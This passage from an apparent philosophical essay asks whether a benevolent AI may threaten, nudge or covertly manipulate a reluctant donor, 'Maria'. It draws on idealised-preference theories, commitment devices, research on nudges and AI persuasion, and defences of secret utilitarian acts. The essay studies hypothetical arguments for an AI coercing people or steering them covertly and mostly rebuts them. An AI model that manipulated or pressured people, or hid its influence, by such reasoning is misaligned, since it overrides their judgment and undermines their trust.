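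Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people a system affects should agree on its standards. Systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's added together. This challenges the idea of a benevolent AI that adds up everyone's good and then decides what to do about Maria. A good assistant would remind her about a form she had asked for help with, but no plausible agreement would allow it to fine her.

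Their proposal makes the AI less dependent on inferring preferences, but an assistant still has to judge whether Maria wants a reminder or wants to hear no more about the programme. It will judge badly if it treats every delay as a refusal. Not everyone would agree on the standards for a system that affects strangers who need the money as well as the donor. Whether an AI should defer to what Maria wants or to what she would want on reflection is a separate moral question.

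If Maria's preferences are partly unformed, though, the AI's questions may help to form them. She may decide to keep the £50 if the AI first asks about her sister, but to give it if the AI first asks about the people the programme treats. Both answers would be sincere. If the AI ordered its questions to get the answer it hoped for, it would then record as her preference something it had helped to produce.

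## Idealised preferences, and whether they would permit pressure

If the order of an AI's questions can change what Maria says she wants, the AI needs a standard for choosing between her answers. One candidate is her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. This standard would let an AI help her with a payment she keeps putting off, even though her behaviour suggests she does not want to make it. It could also let an AI justify threatening her by claiming that her idealised self had agreed to it.

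### Four versions of the idea

In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those that people's behavior shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians should count only true preferences. He thought they should also exclude hostile ones, such as those that come from envy or sadism, because a careful, well-informed person can still be spiteful.

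In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing individual desires by having a person bring the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted a desire as rational if it survived this process. Maria's wish to spend £50 on her sister passes if it persists however often she pictures the people the health programme would treat, and so would a prejudice that no facts could shift.

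The philosopher Peter Railton noticed that a fully informed person may want different things for herself than for someone who lacks her knowledge. A fully informed Maria has no reason to read about charities, but she may want the actual Maria to read about them. In papers from 1986, Railton therefore held that what is good for someone is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

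Railton's adviser is concerned with Lonnie's own good. Such an adviser might tell the Maria who disagrees with the AI to keep her money, because giving it away would do her little good. An AI that wants her ideal self to recommend giving must consider everything that self would want, including for other people.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity by imagining what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together.

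A person's wish to be better can rule out desires that more information alone might leave in place. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, the AI should not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky also describes how far an extrapolation is from the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument to agree, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. The Maria who means to pay is a short distance from paying. The Maria who prefers to support her sister is at least a medium distance from favoring the programme, if she would ever favor it.

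### Whether there is one ideal Maria

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare possible lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like to live. But life in a closed religious community may feel as it does partly because its members have no idea of the alternatives, and an adviser who knows the alternatives cannot experience it that way. She could sample the lives one after another, but the earlier ones may affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she cannot easily compare them.

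Rosati added that so much information might turn the adviser into a different sort of person, and Maria could then ask why this person's wishes should govern her life. Different ways of informing her might also produce different advisers.

Most choices, however, require far less than full information. To advise the Maria who delays, her ideal self needs to know little more than what £50 buys and how long the form takes. The objection is more serious for the Maria who disagrees, because her decision might depend on whether she first imagines her sister losing her flat or a stranger losing a child. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and wants an AI to leave people's options open where the spread is large.

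### The rational agent inside the biased one

Economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices call this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

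One of their examples is an experiment in which students who had received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference in framing doesn't seem like a good reason to double the price, so something seems irrational. But this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Their main example is a man called Joe, who buys cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is. If his reasoning doesn't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, he makes no mistake by taking the food that the display makes him feel like eating.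 His choices can therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends purification in some cases, replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without believing in an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the actual Joe show that he would rather eat fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regret also depends on where he is. In front of a mirror he regrets eating the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Anyone who takes only the first regret as evidence of what Joe truly prefers has to explain why the second doesn't count.

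Hausman is right about some cases. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a customer who pays more than she needs to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. If two charities provide the same treatment equally well and Maria picks the more expensive one because she misread the price, an AI can safely call this an error. Her choice between her sister and the programme is more like Joe's choice of cake, since she cares about both.

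A defender of purification could drop the inner agent and define purified preferences as those that would make a person's choices consistent. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but there may be many ways to make the same person consistent. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The two preferences violated his own theory of rational choice, and reversing either one would have made them consistent. After rewriting the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, he decided that the second preference was a mistake.

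Infante and colleagues doubt that Savage's reflections led to the only correct answer, since he could have given up the first preference instead. But he made the correction himself and accepted the result. If an AI revised Maria's preferences without asking her, she would have done neither. Infante and colleagues do accept that a doctor may need to impose some consistency on a patient's preferences to make a decision for her. An AI might need a similar working model of Maria to help her, but it should not treat the model's output as her permission.

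### Whether idealising replaces a person's values

The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to prove a theorem about cellular automata. The hunter might have become the scientist with a different upbringing, but the post denies that he therefore "really" wants to do mathematics. It argues that learning gives people new final goals as well as better means to their old ones, so an AI that extrapolated the hunter's wishes would be installing values he never had.

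A commenter replied that CEV depends on what the wiser self thinks the earlier self should want, not on what the wiser self wants now. Someone who has seen a film may recommend it to a friend without wanting to see it again. This is Railton's distinction, and it answers many of the post's examples. The wiser hunter, who loves theorems, can still want his earlier self to hunt well. But the wiser self's new values can influence its judgment of what the earlier self should want. If Maria's ideal self has become a committed utilitarian, it may advise her to give up goals she would never agree to abandon.

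It matters how the change came about. If Maria decides to pay for the programme after learning what it does, her existing concern for people explains her decision. But if she pays only after becoming indifferent to her sister, the AI has changed what she cares about. Many cases will be harder to classify. Yudkowsky's measure of distance helps with these, because an AI can at least ask Maria whether she recognises the result as her own view.

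### From an ideal self to a threat

An AI that wanted to pressure Maria could argue as follows. The AI should do what her ideal self wants for her actual self. Her ideal self responds properly to numbers, so it wants her to help more. Her ideal self therefore accepts that the AI should push her.

Most of these theories do not by themselves imply that others may bring about what a person's ideal self wants. Harsanyi was explaining which preferences a utilitarian should count, and Railton was explaining what is good for a person. Yudkowsky's example of Fred also shows that knowing a person's volition does not settle how to act on it. Someone who knows that Fred really wants box B could tell him so, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him learn from his mistake. All but the last could help Fred get what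 he wants, but he may strongly object to some of them.

The claim about numbers treats two different changes to Maria as one. In an earlier example, her wish to help ten people had a weight of 2 units and her wish to help 1,000 people had a weight of 5, while the burden of helping had a weight of 10. If her concern should grow in proportion to the number of people, at least one of the first two weights is wrong.

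| | Wish to help 10 people | Wish to help 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Maria as she is | 2 | 5 |
| Corrected to match her answer for 10 | 2 | 200 |
| Corrected to match her answer for 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 |

Both corrections completely remove her scope insensitivity, but one makes her willing to help 1,000 people and the other leaves her unwilling to help either group. Consistency determines how fast her concern grows with the number of people, but not how much she cares about each stranger, just as it does not determine whether a mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12.

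Seeing the numbers side by side might lead someone to care more, but many of the donors studied by Caviola and colleagues still preferred a local charity after learning that a foreign one did more good. If an AI assumes that everyone's idealised preferences would be generous, it has probably included generosity in its definition of "idealised".

Suppose, though, that Maria's ideal self does want her to pay. It would still compare a threat with other ways of getting her to do it. Let v be the value her ideal self places on her paying, after subtracting what it costs her. Let t be the chance that she pays under a threat, g the chance that she pays with gentler help, and h the harm she suffers if she holds out and the AI punishes her. Leaving aside the fear that a threat causes, her ideal self prefers the threat only if

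(t − g)v > (1 − t)h.

With the figures for the payment form, v is 100 − 10 = 90. Suppose the threat works 80% of the time and the punishment does 30 units of harm. Her ideal self will then choose a form the AI has filled in for her if that works at least 74% of the time. Below that rate, the threat is better for her by her own standards. A penalty of 1.5 units would be much easier to accept than one of 30. The ideal self of the Maria who disagrees may give v a negative value, in which case no threat is acceptable.

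A very altruistic ideal self would accept harsher treatment. If v were 2,000, that self would prefer the gentler method only if it worked almost as often as the threat. The argument for pressure can therefore succeed when someone's ideal self values strangers' lives highly enough and nothing gentler works nearly as well. But the argument then depends mostly on that person's altruism, which the AI cannot assume everyone shares.

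The ideal self also knows that the threat will be made to the actual Maria, who still has the biases that the ideal self lacks. An ideal Maria might respond sensibly to a distant penalty, while the actual Maria would ignore it and then suffer it. A caring adviser would take this into account and might forbid the threat.

Sobel worried that an ideal self might not care in this way. It might look down on its actual self's limited life, as a healthy person might on life after severe brain damage, and even conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. Railton's adviser has to consider what she would want if she took her actual self's place, which gives her some reason to be gentle. An AI could also require the adviser to care about the actual Maria. That is a sensible protection, but it means choosing the adviser partly for the advice she will give.

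Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept that, because people are unreliable at guessing each other's volitions and too ready to interfere for someone's own good. He thought a powerful AI needed different precautions, since granting Fred a wish that would kill him would not be kind. But that exception is meant to protect Fred from a disaster he would regret, and Maria faces no disaster if she keeps her £50.

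An AI that wants Maria's money for other people also has a conflict of interest when it decides what her ideal self would say. Lawyers and doctors often make decisions for people who cannot specify every detail, and the law holds them to fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes designing AI systems to meet similar duties, starting with identifying whose interests a system serves. If the AI serves only Maria, loyalty rules out pressing her for the sake of strangers. If it also serves the strangers, it can balance their interests against hers, but it should not present the result as her own wish.

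### When other people's volitions count

CEV depends on other people's volitions as well as Maria's. Yudkowsky considered giving each individual control over her own wishes, but decided against starting that way because a system of individual control could not later become collective, so any mistakes in its design would be permanent. A collective system could still give individuals control later.

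Christian Rovner, a correspondent, objected that a collective system could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in the initial design would forbid coercion if most people's volitions were in favour of it, and he admitted that the design was wrong if libertarianism was correct. He refused to add a list of inalienable rights because that would let programmers impose their own morality on everyone else. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but could not change its goals.

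Whether CEV would press Maria thus depends partly on what others would want on reflection. CEV weighs wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, clear wish among 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. Few wishes are stronger or clearer than a sick person's wish to live, so the wishes of the people the programme could treat might outweigh those of many reluctant donors.

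But the patients could want treatment without wanting the AI to threaten Maria. They might be just as happy for someone else to pay, and they might not want to live under an AI that threatens people. On the other hand, reflection could change the common view that giving is optional. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would expose accepted practices that later generations would condemn, as people now condemn slavery, and allowing strangers to die for lack of £50 might be one of them. Both Roko's claim that CEV might lead to punishment and any assurance that it would not are therefore speculation.

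Yudkowsky proposed one rule that would favor Maria. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular outcome, and the AI should listen carefully for "no". Forcing Maria to pay looks like steering, although an AI could describe it as preventing deaths. But Maria can't count on this rule, because in the same paper he reclassified it as a possible feature of a good future society. His reason was that building it in from the start might make a poor initial design too hard to replace.

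He also thought such a society should have a few rules that everyone could understand, and that the AI should not optimise every detail of people's lives. A public tax would fit that view better than a personal threat to Maria. But if other people's volitions justify the pressure, the AI should say that it is overruling her rather than claim that she has agreed.

### Agreeing in advance

People sometimes give actual consent to pressure. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas. A Ulysses contract is a similar arrangement in medicine. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to treat her during a future manic episode, even if she refuses at the time.

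Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people in Britain with bipolar disorder about such arrangements and published the results in 2021. Of the 565 who gave written comments, 463, or 82%, were in favor. Most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. They could describe the state they feared because they had experienced it, and nobody had to imagine an ideal self for them.

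Maria could similarly ask the AI to take £20 from her if she has not completed the form by Friday. She would know the penalty, the deadline and the purpose, and she could refuse. A comment on the forum post about CEV warns against confusing what someone would not complain about afterwards with what they would willingly choose. If the AI instead threatened Maria and she later forgave it, she would still not have consented to the threat.

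Even after agreeing, Maria might have a good reason to change her mind by Friday, such as her sister losing her job. Doctors usually have a stronger reason to prefer a patient's earlier decision when she is manic than the AI would have when Maria changes her plans. A fair contract would let her cancel for a reason like her sister's job loss, but not merely because the form is still a nuisance, and the AI would have to judge which reason she had.

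Some people do want to bind themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered clients a savings account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28% of those offered it opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the comparison group.

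Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tried a harsher version with Filipino smokers. Those who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of smokers offered the scheme accepted. The offer raised the share who passed the test by about three percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

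These devices helped some people reach goals they already had. But nearly nine in ten smokers declined to risk their money even for their own health, which is a reason for an AI not to assume consent. They may have doubted that they could quit, disliked the risk or not wanted to quit. Whatever the reason, an AI that imposed the contract on all of them would have pressured many people who had refused it.

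Accepting a contract is also weak evidence that someone understands her own weaknesses. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. Many accepted, and the contracts increased attendance. But the researchers also offered contracts that penalised people for going too often, and about half of those who took the first kind also took the second, which is hard to explain as a well-judged response to laziness. Some people may have been confused about what the contracts were worth to them.

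Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how present-biased they were or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Their model implied that offering the contracts made people worse off on average, and that a payment for each visit could have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

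If Maria asks the AI to fine her, her request is better evidence of consent than the imagined agreement of an ideal self, but she may still be making a mistake. The AI could show her how often she has missed such deadlines, ask her again on another day, and offer to fill in the form for her or pay her a small reward instead. If she still wants the fine, it should be small enough for her to bear if she has misjudged herself.

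## Using people's biases to move them: manipulation, nudges and help

Maria might refuse to let the AI fine her. An AI that knew where her reasoning goes wrong could still try to get the £50 without her consent and without a threat, by choosing what she sees and when. It might do any of the following:

- tell her what £50 buys and how good the evidence is
- help her grasp a large number, by showing her a programme that saves ten lives beside one that saves a thousand for the same money
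- offer her a pledge that starts in two months
- show her a photograph of one sick child, because it has learned that numbers fail to move her
- tell her that another donor will match her gift if she pays by Friday, when there is no such deadline.

The first clearly respects her, the last clearly does not, and the others are harder to classify because they all depend on what the AI knows about her biases.

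### Where manipulation begins

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits flaws in it, though philosophers disagree about the precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each kind fits some ordinary cases poorly. Many people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, although it involves no deception. Dressing up for an interview gives the interviewer hardly any rational evidence about the candidate, but few people would object to it.

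Robert Noggle defends a version of the trickery view. In 1996 he wrote that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters to the choice. In a 2025 book, Noggle extended the idea to pressure. Someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgment also makes a mistake, so he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes.

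In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein treated an influence as manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity to reflect before choosing, which leaves room for judgment about what is sufficient. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that does not respect this capacity, and accepts that no single definition covers every case.

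*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way they do not notice and could not easily discover.

| What the AI does | Noggle: does it lead her into a mistake? | Sunstein: does it engage her judgment? | Susser and colleagues: is it hidden, and does it exploit a weakness? |
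|---|---|---|---|
| Gives plain facts | No, if it selects them fairly | Yes | No |
| Helps with a large number | No | Yes | No, it corrects a weakness |
| Offers a later pledge | No, if she wants to give | Yes, if she can think it over | No, if she knows how it works |
| Shows the photograph | Only if it distorts her feelings or attention | Probably not enough | Yes, unless it tells her why |
| Invents a deadline | Yes | No | Yes |

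The three accounts give different verdicts on the photograph. The child is ill, so Maria's sympathy is appropriate, and if she cares less about the patients than she should, the photograph may bring her feelings closer to Noggle's ideal. But someone has to decide how much she should care. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own view of what is appropriate, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it "influencer-centered". On that account, an AI that sincerely believed Maria should care more could stir up her feelings a great deal without manipulating her, so the account is a weak safeguard against an AI that is confident in its own values.

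Susser and colleagues' test is whether Maria could discover why she is looking at this child. If the AI said, "You didn't seem to take in the figures, so here is one of the patients", she could allow for the effect, and the photograph would no longer be a hidden influence. Disclosure would satisfy Sunstein less easily, because Maria might know exactly how the picture was affecting her and still respond without thinking.

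An AI could also mislead people with true statements, by mentioning only the programme's successes or comparing it only with a charity that does almost nothing. Surgeons face a similar choice when they describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, since some evidence suggests that people are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate.

An AI might also manipulate Maria without anyone planning it. A system that tries thousands of appeals and keeps whichever raise the most money may end up using photographs and false urgency simply because they worked. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so it fits this case poorly. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer does not care whether its method shows people good reasons to act. The system fits this definition well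 because it selects appeals only by the money they raise.

### What has worked for charities and governments

Anna Breman tested the delayed pledge in *Give More Tomorrow* (2011). In her first experiment, a Swedish charity called about 1,100 of its monthly donors and asked some, chosen at random, to increase their payments immediately and others to do so two months later. The average increase was 32% larger among those asked to start later.

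Present bias is one explanation. Suppose giving £50 reduces Maria's satisfaction by 50 units when the money leaves her account and raises it by 55 units afterwards. If she multiplies the value of anything after today by 0.89 (her β), giving today is worth −50 + 0.89 × 55, or about −1, so she declines. A pledge to give in two months is worth 0.89 × (55 − 50), or about 4.5, so she accepts. The pledge lets her decide as she would without present bias.

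When the payment falls due, however, it is worth −1 to her again, and she will cancel it unless cancelling is more trouble than that. The pledge therefore also relies on the bias in another way, because the inertia that used to keep her money in the bank now keeps it going to the programme. This helps Maria if she still means to give, but works against her if her sister has since lost her job and Maria never gets round to stopping the payments. The AI could protect her by asking, a week before each payment, whether she still wants to make it. The cost and the satisfaction would both still be in the future, so present bias would give her no reason to say no.

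Breman's donors already gave every month, so her results may not carry over to people who have never given. Donors may also agree to increase their donations later because they expect to have more money by then, which is either a different mistake or not a mistake.

Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, found a way to work around scope insensitivity. They let donors split a gift between their favorite charity and one that experts considered highly effective. Offering the split increased donations to the effective charities by 76%. Adding matching funds, at a higher rate for donors who gave a larger share to the effective charity, increased them by a further 55%. A website based on the method raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months.

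Splitting works partly because people's satisfaction from supporting a favorite charity depends little on the amount. If satisfaction is proportional to the amount given to the power of 0.2, like the payments in some surveys of public goods, a donor who gives £25 instead of £50 keeps about 87% of the satisfaction and can use the other £25 to do as much good as possible, which she also wants. The method relies on a bias, but it is transparent and leaves her free to give everything to her favorite. It might suit Maria if she prefers a charity in her own town. If she wants to pay her sister's rent instead, half the rent may be of little use.

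Nudges have smaller effects than early research suggested. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which apply behavioral research to government programmes. The journal trials increased the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average. The nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people, increased it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for positive results, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

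A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the same data and reduced the estimate to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Effects varied greatly between studies, so some nudges probably work even if the average one does very little.

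An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be valuable when a nudge costs almost nothing. If an AI sent a message to ten million people like Maria, 140,000 more of them would act. But such a small effect also means that knowing about people's biases gives the AI only modest power over any one of them, at least through the letters, reminders and forms that most nudge units use.

Some harsher methods, such as making people feel guilty, may even reduce giving. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used language models to classify the tactics in 1,017 online conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. People gave in 32.7% of the conversations where the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, and in 56.0% of the others. Persuaders may have turned to guilt when people were already reluctant, which would explain some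 of the gap. The gap shrank but remained after Petrova and colleagues adjusted for how positive and interested the other person seemed.

### Whether persuasive AI needs to exploit people

In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to use only one strategy, sharing concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. This is close to the first of the five methods, so large gains apparently do not require photographs or invented deadlines.

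The experiment does not prove that the facts were responsible. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven kinds of persuasion measured. The gap was widest for helping them make a concrete plan to give (15.0 points), followed by moving them from small commitments to larger ones (12.6) and giving facts about impact (10.3). These ratings may only show that people who felt convinced rated everything highly. But the AI may also have used other tactics despite its instructions, and no group of participants talked to an AI that strictly avoided those tactics.

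Quantity is another possible explanation. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Even true claims may therefore persuade people partly by their number. An AI could test this on Maria by giving her five well-chosen facts and time to check them. If she is persuaded only when she hears forty in ten minutes, their content is probably not the reason.

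*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared strategies AI models used to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

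How much the conversations changed people's minds was largely unrelated to how often they got people to act. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it (the correlation was 0.05). The second experiment found a similar result across eight strategies. Correlations based on so few cases are imprecise, but they are a good reason not to judge an AI's power over behavior from its effect on opinions. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The Maria who agrees with the programme but never pays resembles these existing supporters.

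In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue raised petition signing by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came when the AI could combine any of the strategies, including stirring up emotions and making people imagine regretting their inaction. An AI that gave up the more questionable tactics and helped people plan instead would lose only a few points, at least for an act as easy as signing a petition.

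These were paid participants who had agreed to a conversation, and no one knows how much effect help with planning would have on a monthly payment. Short written appeals seem to give AI a much smaller advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which people divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading posts by humans or by an AI model. The AI's posts raised slightly more. In the first experiment, posts tailored to the wrong kind of person lowered donations, so an AI that misjudged Maria could do worse than one that did not tailor its appeal.

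### The case for exploiting a bias

Facts and planning will not work on everyone. Suppose the AI has tried both, Maria still does not pay, and the AI has good evidence that the photograph would work. This is a generous assumption, because the preference for a single identified victim has replicated poorly. The photograph would frighten her much less than a threat would. Donating would cost her £50 that she can afford, and the money may save someone's life. Showing her the photograph could also be seen as using one bias to cancel another, since it makes her feel for one child some of the concern that she cannot feel for a thousand.

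Defenders of nudges add that influence is unavoidable. The AI has to put something first, whether a number or a face, and Maria will react to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded train to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. This does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door on purpose. The comparison is unfair to the AI in one respect, because the AI does not wish Maria any harm. But the example does show that a particular influence is not justified just because some influence was inevitable.

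Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, most people would want him to. Many philosophers would say there is still a moral reason not to, but that the lives at stake outweigh it. An AI could make the same argument for manipulating Maria, but it would be weaker. The terrorist created the danger and has no right to keep the bomb's location secret, while Maria has endangered nobody and may have the right to decide what to do with her money.

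Henry Sidgwick made an uncomfortable argument for covert influence in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that, on utilitarian principles, it can be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. He added that people should keep even this opinion fairly secret. If everyone knew that the AI chose photographs to get round their judgment, they would stop trusting it, and the policy would do more harm than good, but this harm would not occur if nobody ever found out.

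The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite would know the true morality and manage everyone else by a different one. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that if an act's rightness depends on its consequences, and publicity changes those consequences, some acts will be right only when secret. People may still strongly disapprove of such acts, and their disapproval may be useful, because a society in which people readily deceived each other for the greater good would be worse. On this view, disapproval of the AI's conduct does not prove that the AI acted wrongly.

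Singer's advice about giving is a much milder case. He published his 5% standard in the same book where he said he believed people ought to give more. An AI could likewise ask Maria for £50 and tell her, if she asked, that it thought she should give more.

### Secrecy, error and scale

Kant and John Rawls held that moral principles must be ones that people could acknowledge publicly. Lazari-Radek and Singer reject this as a test of what is right, and a utilitarian AI could reject it too. But Sidgwick's argument works only for acts that stay secret, and an AI that talks to millions of people would have trouble keeping its acts secret.

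Suppose a covert tactic has a one-in-a-million chance of being exposed in each conversation. The canvassers in the experiments on political opinions had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A canvasser who used the tactic in all of them would have about a 1% chance of exposure. An AI that used it in ten million conversations would have a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. Exposure would also do more damage than it would for a canvasser, because everyone who had talked to the AI would have reason to doubt what it told them, including plain facts. The AI might then lose its honest influence, which the experiments suggest is nearly as effective as covert tactics.

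A very capable AI might reduce the risk far below one in a million. That would answer the objection about trust, but an AI that capable is also more dangerous if it is wrong about what is good. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) points out that manipulation, like lying and coercion, replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders who probably know less. Maria may know, for example, that her sister is two weeks from losing her flat. She can weigh this against any facts the AI gives her about the programme, but her knowledge has no effect on the result if the AI bypasses her judgment.

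Honest persuasion also offers some protection against the AI's own mistakes. If the programme were useless, true facts about it would be unimpressive, but a child's photograph would be as persuasive as if the programme worked. This protection is limited, because participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But Maria or a journalist can check a factual claim the next day, which they can't do with a feeling.

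An AI's mistakes are more serious when it influences many people. A thousand fundraisers who misjudge their causes will do so in different ways, and donors can compare the results. If a single AI steers millions of people towards the wrong programme, they all make the same mistake, and there may be nobody left who chose differently and could show that another programme was better. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in the hands of those who build and control it. A benevolent AI would have no selfish motives, but its makers could change its goals and it would still have its influence.

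A more direct objection is that manipulation interferes with people's power to decide for themselves. Susser and colleagues think this is its chief harm, and that it occurs even when manipulation does people no other harm, although they accept that a greater benefit may justify it. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, involves some manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that experiments should settle whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

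Manipulation can even support someone's own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away helps her keep to that decision, though another way would have been better. The Maria who means to pay is in a similar position, but much less is at stake, and the AI can usually help her without manipulation by filling in the form for her or offering her the pledge.

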